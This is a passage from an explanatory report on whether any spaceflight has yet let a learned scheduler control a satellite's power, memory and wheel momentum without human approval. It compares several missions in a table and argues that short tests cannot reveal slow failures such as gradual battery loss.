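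No documented flight has given a learned scheduler unsupervised control over a satellite's power, memory and wheel momentum together. The NOVI flight comes closest in the range of decisions, but its decision-maker may not have been a learned network. Carruthers does use a learned scheduler, but people approve its schedules and operators decide when to desaturate the wheels.

| Case | Battery power | Data memory | Wheel momentum | Time without human approval |
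|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | Network chooses observations within fixed limits | No memory limit among the published rules | Operators set the desaturation times | None |
| Astrobee | Not controlled | Not controlled | No reaction wheels | A few minutes |
| InnoCube | Not controlled | Not controlled | Network commands wheel torque but does not desaturate | Up to 15 minutes |
| AFRL's CubeSat | No control reported | No control reported | No control reported | Less than one orbit |
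| NOVI satellite | Software balances battery charge; learned network not confirmed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Up to 24 hours; operators' role unclear |

Each of these flights left out the hardest part of the problem, which is managing power, memory and attitude together. InnoCube's network could turn the satellite without accounting for whether the turn would leave enough energy for the next eclipse. The Carruthers network has to respect power limits but never has to choose between slowing a fast wheel and charging a low battery. An onboard scheduler would face such choices many times a day.

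The flights with learned control on board were also too short to reveal slow failures. A battery that loses 2% of its capacity per orbit would lose only about 0.3% in a 15-minute test, which is too little to notice. Over 24 hours, or about 15 orbits, it would lose 30%. Shield AI has not published the battery's charge at the beginning and end of the NOVI experiment, which could help show whether such a loss occurred.

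Even a full day of fifteen orbits without a failure would be compatible with a risk of up to 18% per orbit, by the same calculation that gave an upper limit for the simulated flights. Carruthers has a much longer record, but it consists of schedules that two teams had approved, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unsupervised network would fail.

Lu and colleagues also found no such flight in their review. They counted a case as a test in orbit only if the learned policy ran on board and used real measurements to affect what happened next, which excludes ground-based schedulers like the one for Carruthers. Their review covers research papers, so it could miss flights that companies or armed forces announced only in the press or kept secret.

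JPL has been preparing a longer test of onboard scheduling, a one-year demonstration in 2026 and 2027 in which satellites divide tasks among themselves. It lists an extension to 50 spacecraft as a later step. A year in low Earth orbit includes more than 5,000 orbits, enough to reveal a battery that slowly runs down or reaction wheels that slowly speed up. The demonstration would provide evidence about learned schedulers only if a trained policy makes the decisions, and JPL's project outline does not specify one.
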